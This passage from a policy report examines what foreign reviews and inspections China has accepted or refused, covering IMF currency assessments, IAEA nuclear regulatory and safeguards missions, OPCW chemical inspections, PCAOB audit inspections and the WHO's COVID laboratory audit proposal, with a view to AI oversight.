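Some critics think the IMF's estimate was too low. *The Renminbi Appears to be Undervalued by 30 Percent*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, applies the IMF's method to a larger surplus, on the grounds that China's official data understate the true one. Chinese customs figures do show a much bigger trade surplus than those the IMF uses, and IMF staff asked China to explain the difference better.

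The IMF does not collect China's statistics. In 2009 its officials said that they checked China's figures against other data, such as Hong Kong's and Japan's, and found them broadly consistent. Such checks can reveal a discrepancy, but IMF staff still have to ask the government to explain it. In 2026 staff called China's data "broadly adequate" for their purposes and listed several gaps, including a lack of detailed figures on spending in the economy, the finances of bodies outside the official budget and intervention in currency markets.

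China's response to these requests was mixed. Officials promised to publish more detail on foreign investment income and financial flows in March 2026. They had no immediate plans to publish more on spending, because they considered production data the right way to measure China's economy.

Staff also estimated that industrial policy, the government's support for chosen industries, cost about 4 percent of GDP a year. They thought it directed money and workers to less productive uses, which lowered GDP by about 2 percent. They advised China to cut support that did not correct a clear market failure and to spend more on households.

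IMF staff and Chinese officials disagreed about what to count as public debt. Many Chinese local governments borrow through companies they control, known as local government financing vehicles. Staff counted these companies' debts as the government's and put public debt at 117 percent of GDP in 2024. Chinese officials included only the part that local governments explicitly backed, which gave a figure of 68.7 percent, and the IMF published both figures.

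IMF staff described China's record of following IMF advice as mixed. China had raised the retirement age, eased monetary policy and published data on some hidden local debt, but had made little progress on closing failed property developers or cutting industrial subsidies. Staff also repeated some of FATF's criticisms, including the weak rules on China's own senior officials, although the IMF had trained China in June 2025 for its next FATF evaluation, which the IMF will lead.

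### What China's Executive Director objected to

Zhang thanked IMF staff and agreed with much of their advice. He welcomed their higher growth forecasts and said that China shared their aim of relying more on household consumption. But he plainly rejected the basis for the undervaluation estimate, which was their assessment that China's external position was stronger than economic fundamentals justified.

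He argued that staff had ignored trade restrictions, geopolitics and temporary effects, such as companies shipping goods early to avoid American tariffs. He also criticised the model for leaving out capital flows and treating very different countries alike. He wrote that China had "no need or intention" to gain a trade advantage by letting its currency fall.

Some of these objections were fair. Staff admitted they did not yet know how much of the rise in exports came from early shipments, and they called their assessment preliminary. The objection about intentions was beside the point, because staff had not accused China of pushing the renminbi down. They attributed its fall of about 14 percent in real terms since 2021 mainly to low inflation in China, as Zhang did.

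Zhang called the estimates for industrial policy "significantly overstated". IMF staff had studied listed companies and extended the results to unlisted firms, which Chinese officials said received less support. Zhang also objected to counting cheap land, broad tax breaks and credit as industrial policy, and said that the figures for China, the United States and Europe were not comparable. His point about unlisted firms is serious, but his point about land and credit is weaker, since selling land or lending money cheaply to favoured industries is a common way to subsidise them.

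Zhang also disputed the IMF's definition of government debt and its description of China's fiscal expansion as modest. He asked staff to update their exchange-rate assessment promptly once the IMF had finished reviewing its model, to avoid "sending misleading signals".

### What happened after publication

The update gave China a worse result. The IMF's final estimate for 2025, released in July 2026, was that the renminbi was undervalued by 21.3 percent, up from 8.5 percent for 2024, according to OMFIF's *IMF and exchange rates* (2026), a commentary from a think tank that follows central banks. Staff had raised their figure for China's surplus and lowered the level they considered appropriate. The IMF published the new estimates in its *External Sector Report* (2026), an annual survey of 30 economies that used the latest version of the model. The Directors still saw problems with the method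 and urged caution in interpreting the results for individual countries.

Other governments and institutions have used the IMF's numbers against China. Yicai's *Is the Renminbi Really Undervalued?* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, cited IMF research when she told an audience in Brussels that the renminbi was undervalued by 15 to 16 percent. Being reviewed therefore has a real downside for China. The IMF cannot make China change its exchange rate, but its estimates carry more weight than those of a rival government.

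China has answered by repeating its case. In an October statement published in Yicai's *PBOC's View on the RMB Exchange Rate*, the People's Bank of China wrote that market forces played a decisive role in setting the exchange rate and that competitive industries drove the growth in trade. A week later, the IMF's Asia director repeated the 21.3 percent estimate and said that China's efforts to raise demand were not enough, according to the Thai news report *IMF&World Bank* from RYT9.

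China has continued to work with the IMF despite the argument. On 4 December Xuan Changneng, a deputy governor of the central bank, spoke at a research conference held by the IMF's Shanghai centre, Yicai reported. He questioned the "so-called" imbalances in the world economy and encouraged the centre to do more field research in China.

The next consultation is due on the usual 12-month cycle, so the IMF's Board should discuss China again in about February 2027. The IMF did not appear to have announced a new mission by 5 December 2026, but this does not indicate a problem, because the previous mission was still in China on 5 December 2025.

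### Did China change, or did the IMF?

Both China and the IMF changed their approach, but the IMF moved first. China had published the IMF's criticism of its currency since 2005, and consultations stopped only after the IMF introduced a label that could have led to a finding of manipulation. They resumed when the IMF dropped the label. In 2026, IMF staff called China's external position "stronger" than fundamentals implied, a much milder way of saying that its currency was undervalued. They blamed this mostly on weak demand in China.

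The IMF has been cautious in public too. At the end of the December 2025 mission, it called for a more flexible exchange rate but did not explicitly recommend a stronger one, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2025). The Directors' summary, published in February, did not mention undervaluation. OMFIF complained that the IMF had long held back on exchange rates and still avoided discussing its own striking estimates.

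The substance of the criticism, though, has become more specific. China refused to publish the staff's conclusion in 2009 and published it without a figure in 2010. By 2026 it was willing to publish a range for the undervaluation and an estimate of what its industrial policy cost. Asia Business Daily's *IMF Says China’s Economic Policies Burden Global Economy* counted more than ten uses of the term "external imbalances" in the latest report. Softer wording alone cannot explain why China agreed to publish all this, so China has probably become more tolerant of criticism.

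China also has less to gain from keeping IMF staff reports secret. Since 2012, the IMF has published an annual survey of the largest economies that includes its estimate for China's currency, so withholding a staff report would not keep that estimate out of the news for long. A refusal would also attract attention, and publication lets China include its reply.

This history suggests that China would accept detailed criticism of its AI oversight from foreign reviewers more readily than a formal verdict that it had broken a commitment. Whether China would now tolerate such a verdict is untested, because the IMF has not tried to apply one to China's currency since withdrawing the labels in 2009.

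## What has China let the IAEA review in its nuclear regulation?

China has invited the IAEA to review its civilian nuclear regulator three times since 2010, most recently in July 2025. The full reports on the first two reviews are public. The reviewers found serious faults in 2010, and China had corrected most of them by 2016. Much less is public about two other IAEA missions, which examined how China guards its nuclear material. None of these reviews covered China's military nuclear facilities.

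The IAEA had already assessed the regulator in 2000 and 2004 under an older programme, according to *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to People's Republic of China* (2010), the IAEA's full report on the first of the three missions.

### How a mission works

After a government requests a mission, the team leader and IAEA staff meet the regulator to settle the review's scope, the team's size and its possible members. For the 2010 mission, they met for two days in April, three months before the team arrived.

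Next the regulator assesses itself by answering an IAEA questionnaire and comparing its laws and practices with IAEA safety standards, then draws up a plan to correct the weaknesses it finds. The standards require, for example, that the regulator have enough competent staff and that plant operators be made responsible for safety. China's regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, sent its self-assessment to the IAEA in May 2010, and the reviewers read it before they travelled.

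The mission lasts nearly two weeks. Each reviewer takes a subject, such as licensing or emergency planning, and interviews the officials responsible for it. Reviewers also watch the regulator's staff at work in facilities. In 2010 these included the Qinshan nuclear power plant, a Beijing hospital and a waste disposal site in Guangdong. That year's team also interviewed people from the health ministry and two large state-owned nuclear companies.

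The team makes three kinds of findings. Recommendations are changes China needs to make to meet the IAEA's requirements, suggestions are desirable improvements, and good practices are things other countries could copy. The 2010 report lists the relevant IAEA requirement above each recommendation, so readers can check what standard the reviewers applied.

The government has a chance to influence the wording of a mission's report. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to China* (2016) includes the programme for the second mission. The team was to hand over a draft at the end of the first week. Chinese officials would then discuss the conclusions with individual reviewers, send written comments and sit in on a discussion of the text. On the last evening, the team would go through the executive summary with them.

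This gives the government more contact with the reviewers than an IMF consultation does, though the reviewers still decide what to do with the comments. Neither of the two published reports has a section for the government's objections, so readers cannot tell what the two sides argued about.

### The three missions

| | July 2010 | August to September 2016 | June to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of review | Full | Follow-up | Full |
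| Experts from national authorities | 17, from 15 countries | 11, from 10 countries | 20, from 17 countries |
| IAEA staff | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Leader's country | United Kingdom | Canada | United Kingdom |
| Reactors operating in China | 11 | 32 | 59 |
| Reactors under construction | 28 | 24 | 32 |
| New recommendations | 39 | 3 | Not public |
| New suggestions | 40 | None | Not public |

The 22 experts the IAEA announced in 2010 included five of its own staff, one of whom was an administrative assistant. The 2016 team had 14 members, counted the same way. It came mainly to check what China had done about the earlier findings, but also examined environmental monitoring and China's response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster.

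The third mission ended on 11 July 2025 and covered more than the first. It reviewed the transport of radioactive material and patients' exposure to radiation, which the 2010 review had left out, and it also covered the overlap between safety and security. Its 24 members included experts from the United States, Britain, France and Russia, and Japan sent an observer, according to the IAEA (2025). The Americans took part a few months after the United States and China had raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 percent.

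China's government has also asked the IAEA to review individual plants. In June 2025, another IAEA team spent 17 days at the San'ao nuclear power plant to assess its safety before it began commercial operation (IAEA, 2025).

### What happened to the 2010 findings

The 2010 team made 79 recommendations and suggestions. In 2016 the follow-up team judged that China had dealt with 62 of them. It closed another nine because China had made progress on them and the team was confident that China would finish them. The other eight stayed open.

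The nine closed recommendations were the least certain. For example, the 2010 reviewers had recommended that China's new nuclear laws make operators primarily responsible for safety. The follow-up team closed this recommendation because a draft law did so, although the legislature had not yet passed the bill.

The follow-up team was stricter about overlapping responsibilities. The 2010 reviewers had found that the nuclear regulator and the health ministry both supervised workers' radiation exposure, kept separate records and possibly used different thresholds for investigating a dose. In 2016 the regulator told the team about meetings with the health authorities and showed it a notice dividing responsibilities in medicine. But on a visit to an irradiation facility, reviewers learned that a third authority, the work safety administration, had recently taken over some of the health ministry's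 duties and did not coordinate with the nuclear regulator. The team left both findings on the subject open.

The review also found that China had no single long-term strategy for radioactive waste. China had set up a fund for spent fuel and made plans for the next few years and decades, but the reviewers asked who would monitor a closed waste repository if its operator ceased to exist. China had not finished aligning its rules for research reactors and fuel plants with the IAEA's. Its rules also did not require independent experts to verify the safety analyses in an operator's application, although this was already the practice.

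China had closed about 90 percent of the findings in six years, but that figure can mislead because one recommendation may call for a new national law and another for an internal procedure. The IAEA warns against using the number of findings to judge a regulator's quality, or comparing it between countries.

### Did the regulator get enough staff and money?

In 2010 the regulator had 59 people at headquarters, about 200 in its six regional offices and about 230 in its technical support centre. They supervised 11 operating reactors and 28 under construction, as well as fuel plants, research reactors and radioactive sources. Both the regulator's managers and the reviewers thought this was too few people. The government had already approved an increase to 331 people in the regional offices and 600 at the centre, but the reviewers doubted that the regulator could recruit experienced staff when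 the nuclear industry paid more.

By 2016 the regulator reported having 85 staff at headquarters, 331 in the regional offices and 600 at the centre. Its budget for nuclear and radiation safety had risen from 11 million to 45 million yuan, and a research base costing about 749 million yuan was under construction. Officials told the team that the pay gap with industry had narrowed and that a vacancy could attract hundreds of applicants. The team closed the recommendations on staffing and funding.

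The 2016 staff figures for the regional offices and the centre are identical to those the government had approved six years earlier, so they may count authorised posts rather than people at work. The follow-up report also gives lower staffing before the increase than the first team recorded, with 100 people rather than 200 in the regional offices and 162 rather than 230 at the centre.

Staff roughly doubled by 2016 according to the first team's figures, but tripled according to the later ones. The number of operating reactors almost tripled over the same period. The follow-up team closed the recommendation without explaining the difference between the staffing figures, even though it affects any judgment of whether the regulator had kept up with the industry.

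The review was not the main reason for the increase, which the government had approved before the 2010 team reported. The follow-up team wrote that China strengthened the regulator "especially after the Fukushima Accident". The regulator had also asked for more technical capacity in its self-assessment. The reviewers probably helped it make that case to the rest of the government, but they are unlikely to have changed the government's mind by themselves.

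Staffing came up again in the 2025 mission, which included a special discussion of the shortage caused by China's growing number of reactors. China had 59 in operation that year. Mark Foy, the team leader and a former head of Britain's nuclear regulator, said that China would need to recruit and train many more regulatory staff in the coming years. He also praised the regulator's use of technology, and the team listed its AI tools for decision-making, supervision and managing knowledge as a good practice.

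The IAEA's announcement did not give the current number of staff. In 2010 officials expected to employ 2,000 people by 2020, but it is unclear whether they did. The workload is still growing. By May 2026 China had 60 operating reactors and 36 under construction, according to China National News' *China's nuclear generation capacity increased by 87% in a decade* (2026), which draws on US government data.

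Reviewers on all three missions have warned about staffing. The regulator had grown a great deal by 2016, so China did not simply ignore the warnings. China has also built reactors more slowly than planned, which gave the regulator more time. The 2010 team expected around 100 units to be in operation or under construction by 2020, and in 2016 the government still expected about 90. China reached that level only around 2025.

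### How independent is the regulator?

A nuclear regulator has to be able to delay or shut down a reactor that powerful companies and ministries want to run. The 2010 reviewers found no problem with the place of China's regulator in the government. It belonged to the environment ministry, separate from the bodies that promoted nuclear power.

The reviewers were much less satisfied with the regulator's legal and practical standing. They wrote that it existed "as a name rather than a real body", because the environment ministry ran its personnel and finances and the regulator's head also had to manage a large ecology department. The China Atomic Energy Authority, which promotes the nuclear industry, controlled the official channel to the IAEA. The reviewers found the legal framework comprehensive but fragmented and somewhat out of date. They recommended that China speed up two planned laws,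 a Nuclear Safety Act and an Atomic Energy Act. IAEA reviewers had already noted such plans in 2004.

Six years later, China had expanded the regulator's main department into three, and the regulator had its own staff at China's mission to the IAEA in Vienna. The Nuclear Safety Act was still a draft. The team could read the version the regulator had submitted to the legislature in 2013, but not the latest one, because it was not yet public. Officials assured the reviewers that the latest draft still provided for an independent regulator, transparency and the operator's responsibility for safety.

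The reviewers left the recommendation open. According to the IAEA (2016), they stressed that the Atomic Energy Act should keep the regulator separate from bodies whose interests could unduly influence its decisions. They also wanted China to make sure the act would not restrict the regulator's powers.

China's legislature passed the Nuclear Safety Law in September 2017, and it took effect on 1 January 2018. The law contains all three provisions that officials had promised the reviewers. Article 4 makes independent regulation a principle of nuclear safety, Article 5 gives the operator full responsibility for the safety of its facilities, and one chapter covers disclosing information and involving the public. The legislature did not pass the Atomic Energy Law until September 2025, two months after the third mission.

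The Nuclear Safety Law made the regulator more independent of the industry, but not of the government. The regulator is still part of the environment ministry, and its head is a vice-minister. China's leaders can reorganise it or replace its head, as governments elsewhere often can, and Chinese courts cannot stop them. The IAEA requires that safety decisions be free from undue influence, which is a narrower requirement than full political independence. China could formally meet it while still expecting its regulator to follow the leadership's priorities.

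In 2025 Foy described the regulator as "capable and independent". The IAEA's announcement mentioned no case of the regulator overruling a nuclear company or another ministry, which would have been the best evidence for his view. Still, the reviewers had one main authority whose independence they could examine, and China has no comparable regulator for AI.

### What the reviews left out

The 2010 mission did not cover nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear material and facilities from theft, sabotage and other deliberate attacks. China invited the IAEA to review this separately in 2017. An eight-member team on a two-week physical protection mission examined China's laws and the security at the Fangjiashan nuclear plant in Zhejiang province, according to China Daily's *UN nuclear watchdog conducts first security advisory mission in China*.

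China let a team led by an expert from an American national laboratory see how it protected a nuclear plant, which is more sensitive than how it writes regulations. It was much less willing to let the public read the team's conclusions.

China did not publish the team's recommendations in detail, and the China Atomic Energy Authority emphasised the team's praise. The one recommendation made public was to speed up nuclear security legislation, as reported in Electricity Forum's *International Atomic Energy Agency agency commends China's nuclear security*.

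Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of weak points at a nuclear plant would help an attacker. Other countries generally keep such reports confidential too. But the secrecy means outsiders have to take China's word that it has corrected any weaknesses.

The IAEA returned in 2026 for a 12-day follow-up. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, the team agreed that China's whole nuclear security system had improved and found several good practices. It was the first such review to include the protection of a small modular reactor, a compact reactor that can be partly built in a factory. Xinhua's report mentioned no recommendations.

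None of these missions covered China's military nuclear activities, which include its nuclear weapons and the sites where they are designed, made and stored, its submarine reactors, and any production of nuclear material for military use. The 2010 and 2016 teams reviewed the regulation of civilian facilities, and officials told the 2016 team that the new safety law would also be limited to civilian facilities. Article 92 of the final law leaves military nuclear safety to separate rules made by the government and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

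IAEA safety reviews of other nuclear-armed states do not cover their weapons programmes either, but this exclusion still leaves a large gap in what outsiders know about nuclear safety in China. An accident at a military reactor could also harm the public, and the published reviews do not help anyone judge how likely that is.

### What China published and what its media reported

The full 2010 and 2016 reports are available in English, although Chinese authorities told the IAEA in September 2016 that they would publish only the executive summary of the 2016 report.

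In July 2025 the IAEA announced that the Chinese government planned to make the third report public. The agency expected to deliver the final version in about three months, so China should have received it by around October 2025. As of early December 2026, neither China nor the IAEA appeared to have published it. The delay may have an innocent explanation, such as a slow official review of the text, but translation alone probably doesn't explain a delay of more than a year.

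Chinese state media have given a more flattering picture than the IAEA. China Daily covered the 2025 mission in a story by Hou (2025), in *IAEA highly commends China's nuclear, radiation safety regulation*, which opened with the experts' praise for the regulator's use of digital tools and AI. The IAEA had listed four examples of recommended improvements. China Daily reported three:

- clearer strategies for protecting people in a nuclear emergency
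- a documented process for planning inspections
- better procedures for keeping rules in line with IAEA standards

It left out the fourth, a comprehensive programme for overseeing safety culture (how seriously managers and workers take safety in practice). This was arguably the most awkward of the four because it concerns how people behave rather than what a document contains.

Xinhua used the same headline as China Daily. Its story, *IAEA highly commends China's nuclear, radiation safety regulation* (Zheng, Gao and Chen, 2025), attributed the high praise to the environment ministry, the regulator's parent body. World Nuclear News, a trade publication, led with the warning about staff in *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*. Both accounts were accurate but incomplete, because the IAEA had put praise and a warning in its first two paragraphs.

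Chinese officials have continued to use the review this way. In April 2026 Dong Baotong, the head of the regulator, cited the good practices the reviewers had identified, China Daily reported. That month he also presented China's report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty whose members review one another's reports. Other countries "highly praised" China's performance, according to GMT8 Press' *The Chinese national report received high praise from all parties* (2026). China was also one of 11 countries that submitted their reports late.

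The People's Bank of China was similarly selective about FATF's findings in 2019. In both cases, readers could find the criticism in the international body's own documents. For the 2025 nuclear review, though, the only such document so far is a short announcement.

### Are invited reviews too polite to be useful?

There is good reason to suspect that reviewers go easy on a government that has invited them. The government helps set the scope, comments on the draft and can decline to invite the IAEA again. Many reviewers work for regulators that will host a mission themselves. Some come from countries with a commercial interest in China's nuclear industry. Pakistan, for example, has bought several Chinese reactors, and it supplied a member of all three teams and the deputy leader of the first.

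Readers can also learn little about China in particular from the IAEA's compliments. World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds* describes a similar follow-up mission to Britain. That team praised Britain's strong commitment to safety, noted its progress and warned about recruitment. China received almost the same verdict in 2025. The IAEA probably writes most of its announcements this way, although the two regulators might have similar strengths and problems.

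The full reports are much more critical. Reviewers wrote that China's regulator was hardly a real body and had too few people to do its job, which a team that only wanted to please its hosts would not have written. Officials gave the follow-up team a plausible account of their progress on overlapping responsibilities, but the team checked it at a facility, rejected it, and kept the findings open.

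The reviewers' bigger weakness was that they depended on what officials told them. They accepted staff figures that did not match the previous mission's, and they relied on assurances about a draft law they could not read. Unlike the IAEA's safeguards inspectors at some nuclear sites, they had no right to demand records or arrive unannounced. They could therefore miss a hidden problem at a plant, especially if the regulator had missed it too.

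The objection about politeness therefore applies mainly to the announcements, not the full reports. Without the missing 2025 report, outsiders do not know how many findings the team made, how many people the regulator employs or whether China has dealt with all eight findings left open in 2016.

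## Which foreign inspections has China accepted, and which has it refused?

In addition to peer review, China has accepted a good deal of foreign inspection, though it has been selective about the terms. International inspectors have visited its chemical plants hundreds of times, and American regulators have examined the files of Chinese audit firms since 2022. Its best-known refusal came in 2021, when it rejected a World Health Organization (WHO) plan that included laboratory audits in Wuhan.

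### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens part of each member's civilian chemical industry to inspection. It covers industry because many ordinary chemicals, including some found in pesticides and plastics, can also be used to make weapons. Members declare the plants that make or use such chemicals above certain quantities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) chooses which of these plants to inspect, usually giving two to five days' notice.

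Inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's equipment and records, and look for signs of the most dangerous chemicals. The host can protect trade secrets unrelated to the treaty, but it cannot choose which declared plants the inspectors visit.

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) reports that China had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial facilities. The government says no other member has received as many. In a 2015 statement on the OPCW website, China put the total at more than 400, so it has received roughly 30 a year since then.

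The total is high mainly because China has a large chemical industry, with more declared facilities than any other member. Even so, for more than 25 years China has let foreign inspectors into factories that the inspectors chose.

Most of the other 193 inspections probably concerned chemical weapons that Japanese troops left in China at the end of the Second World War. The treaty requires Japan to destroy them, and the OPCW checks the work. By September 2024, the two countries had declared more than 127,000 abandoned items, and inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 105,000 (OPCW, 2024).

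China complains that Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China because it paid too little attention to the task, and that it has not fully disclosed where the weapons are. Japan has blamed some of the delay on the pandemic, and China's own account mentions that weapons underground and under water are technically difficult to find. Beijing wants the OPCW to verify the destruction more strictly, which is easy for it to support because Japan is the country being held to account.

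The convention also provides for a much more intrusive procedure, the challenge inspection. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the OPCW to send inspectors to any site, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No member used this procedure in the treaty's first 25 years, although the United States has said in several compliance reports that it cannot certify China's compliance, citing Chinese research on toxins and drug-based agents. China's long record with the OPCW therefore shows that it accepts routine checks, but not how it would respond to an inspection that began with an accusation.

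### Nuclear safeguards at sites China chooses

The IAEA reviews China's nuclear regulator by invitation, but the agency's safeguards inspectors work under a legal agreement that China signed in 1988. The agreement gives them much less access than they have in most countries.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept full safeguards, so the IAEA can check that they keep this promise. The five made no such promise, and each has a voluntary safeguards arrangement with the IAEA instead.

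| | Full safeguards | China's voluntary arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| What is open to inspection | All nuclear material in peaceful use in the country | Facilities on a list that China draws up |
| Who chooses where inspectors go | The IAEA, across all facilities | The IAEA, from China's list |
| Whether the state can withdraw material | Only in limited cases, such as export | Yes |
| What the IAEA can conclude | Whether the country's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use | Whether material at the selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards under the agreement |

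The IAEA confirmed that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states in 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. For China and the other four nuclear-weapon states, however, its conclusion covered only material in "selected facilities", Nuclear Engineering International reported.

China has put 30 facilities on its list of those the IAEA may inspect, including power reactors, research reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a nuclear fuel production line. The figure comes from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), which does not give the number the IAEA actually inspects. China had about 60 operating power reactors at the time, so the list probably leaves out much of the civilian industry, although some facilities may contain more than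 one reactor. The United States and Britain have offered the IAEA a wider choice of civilian sites, while France and Russia have also been selective.

The IAEA has little reason to inspect many of these sites. China already has nuclear weapons and may legally make more, so checking that a power station has not diverted fuel to a bomb offers little reassurance. Inspections in China can still be useful for other reasons. For example, the IAEA and China jointly worked out how to apply safeguards to a new type of gas-cooled reactor, which should help inspectors if other countries build one.

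China was also the first of the five to bring an additional protocol into force, in 2002. In most countries, the protocol helps the IAEA look for undeclared nuclear activity, but China's version mainly gives the agency information about Chinese nuclear dealings with other countries.

Beijing is much more guarded about its weapons. It has declined to join disarmament talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than theirs. In its 2026 report, the foreign ministry opposed a universal template for verifying disarmament and said verification measures should be tied to specific treaties. It also wants nuclear transparency to be voluntary. In March 2026 China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to see a decommissioned nuclear site in Chongqing, where construction had stopped at 85 percent complete. Such a visit creates no obligations for China, because the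 host picks the site and the guests have no right to check anything.

China has signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It agreed to host 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory, and has already built all but one of the stations. They help detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world, including in China. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but these cannot begin until it enters into force.

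### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit firms

Companies that sell shares in the United States must publish audited accounts, and US law lets a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspect their auditors wherever those auditors are based. The PCAOB inspects audit firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. Its staff read the work papers in which auditors record how they checked a company's accounts.

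China obstructed these inspections for more than a decade. It argued that work papers could contain state secrets and that foreign regulators had no right to exercise their powers in China. A revised securities law that took effect in March 2020 banned foreign regulators from carrying out investigations directly in China. The United States answered that the companies had chosen to raise money in the United States, and that investors there deserved the same protection wherever the auditor was based.

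Congress increased the consequences of refusal in December 2020 by passing the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a foreign authority was blocking complete inspections, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, would ban trading in the shares of companies that used the affected auditors. The PCAOB made its first such finding about mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. The SEC began naming companies at risk in March 2022, and up to 200 Chinese companies could have lost their American listings, according to National Law Review.

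The US and China reached an agreement on audit inspections on 26 August 2022. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), it let US inspectors choose firms and audits without consulting the Chinese authorities, read complete work papers, keep the information they needed, and interview everyone involved in an audit.

The China Securities Regulatory Commission, which signed for China alongside the finance ministry, described the same agreement differently. It said that the Americans would obtain documents through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews. It stressed that the terms bound both sides equally and that China could inspect American firms too. The two accounts are compatible, since the Americans decide what to examine, while Chinese officials hand over the papers and take part in the interviews. The officials' presence may well make auditors less frank.

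Two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, China Life and three other large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, citing costs and low trading volume. Their departure meant that American inspectors would have no right to inspect the audits of their future accounts, which may have made the agreement easier for Beijing to accept.

The first inspections took place in Hong Kong that autumn. On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had been able to conduct complete inspections for the first time. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, confirmed in *Statement on PCAOB’s Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022) that inspectors could choose any audit and had seen the papers without redactions. The finding reset the three-year clock, but later that month Congress shortened it to two years.

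The PCAOB's chair said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created", as quoted in Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. American officials had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports the claim. China agreed within two years of the law, after more than ten years of failed negotiation.

The inspectors' findings since then suggest that the access is real. The PCAOB published its first reports on mainland and Hong Kong firms in May 2023, and that November it fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. By the fourth year of inspections, it had reported serious failings at every Chinese and Hong Kong firm it had inspected, a board member said in a speech published as PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors*. If China had been hiding the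 important files, the results would probably have been cleaner. Gensler noted that first inspections had turned up many faults in other countries too, so the findings do not prove that Chinese audits are unusually bad.

The main American worry now is that companies can avoid the arrangement. The board member said that about 70 mainland Chinese companies had listed in the United States so far that year, most with auditors based outside China. The PCAOB can inspect those auditors in their home countries, but much of the evidence about the companies remains in China. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told the Senate Banking Committee that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

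The inspections have continued all the same. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit there by a PCAOB head, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). He watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai and met China's top securities regulator and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing. The American side repeated that it would not lower its standards for China. Washington is examining the agreement more closely, but China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) suggests that both governments want to keep it.

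### The COVID-19 laboratory audits that China refused

A WHO team of international experts arrived in Wuhan on 14 January 2021, under an agreement China and the WHO had made the previous July. The team worked with Chinese scientists, and in their joint report in March they judged a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely" to have caused the pandemic. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that all hypotheses remained open and that the team had struggled to get raw data. According to Health Policy Watch, the United States called the study "insufficient and inconclusive".

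On 16 July 2021 Tedros proposed five priorities for a second phase. They included "audits of relevant laboratories and research institutions" in the area of the first known human cases, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO eyes China lab audits next in COVID origin probe* (2021). He also wanted more studies in the places where the virus seemed to have circulated earliest.

Six days later, Zeng Yixin, deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the WHO's plan to study the virus's origin. He said political manipulation and disrespect for scientific facts had compromised it (Wang and Zhang, 2021, *China rejects 'compromised' WHO plan for study of virus origin*). He particularly objected that one of the plan's main research objectives was to investigate whether Chinese breaches of laboratory rules had caused a leak.

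Zeng presented China's counter-proposal, which was that researchers should not repeat first-phase work that had reached a clear conclusion, and should look for early cases and animal hosts in several countries, according to China's National Health Commission (2021). The foreign minister, Wang Yi, also objected that the plan was inconsistent with the resolution that WHO members had passed in 2020, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

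Wang had a point about the resolution, which asked the WHO to identify the virus's animal source and how it reached people, but did not mention laboratories. However, the virus could also have reached people through a leak from a laboratory studying an animal virus, so the resolution did not clearly rule out an audit.

China's claim that the first phase had settled the matter was weaker. The team had visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the centre of the leak theory, for only a few hours and had not audited it. In *China Rejects WHO Plan for Next Phase of COVID Origins Investigation*, Fletcher and Hoecklin (2021) described the second phase as more rigorous. Tedros had asked China for more openness and raw data, according to DW's *China slams WHO's 'arrogance' over COVID probe* (2021), and the United States wanted independent experts to have full access to original data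 and samples. Critics could also argue that an audit was the best way for China to clear the laboratory's name.

Chinese officials had some reason to doubt that an audit would clear them. More than 18 months after the outbreak, an audit could have found evidence of a leak but could hardly have proved that there was none. By then the leak theory was also part of the political conflict between Washington and Beijing. China would have risked a damaging finding, with little chance that its critics would accept a favorable one. The same reasoning would apply whether or not there had been a leak, so the refusal is weak evidence of one.

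China had not agreed to any treaty that gave the WHO a right to audit its laboratories. Under the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on disease outbreaks, states must share public health information with the WHO but can decline its offers to send a team, so the WHO could only keep asking. In June 2025, a WHO expert group reported that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin for Covid-19. The group said it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not provided the information it requested about the Wuhan laboratories. China maintains that it has shared what it should.

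### The climate compromise of 2009

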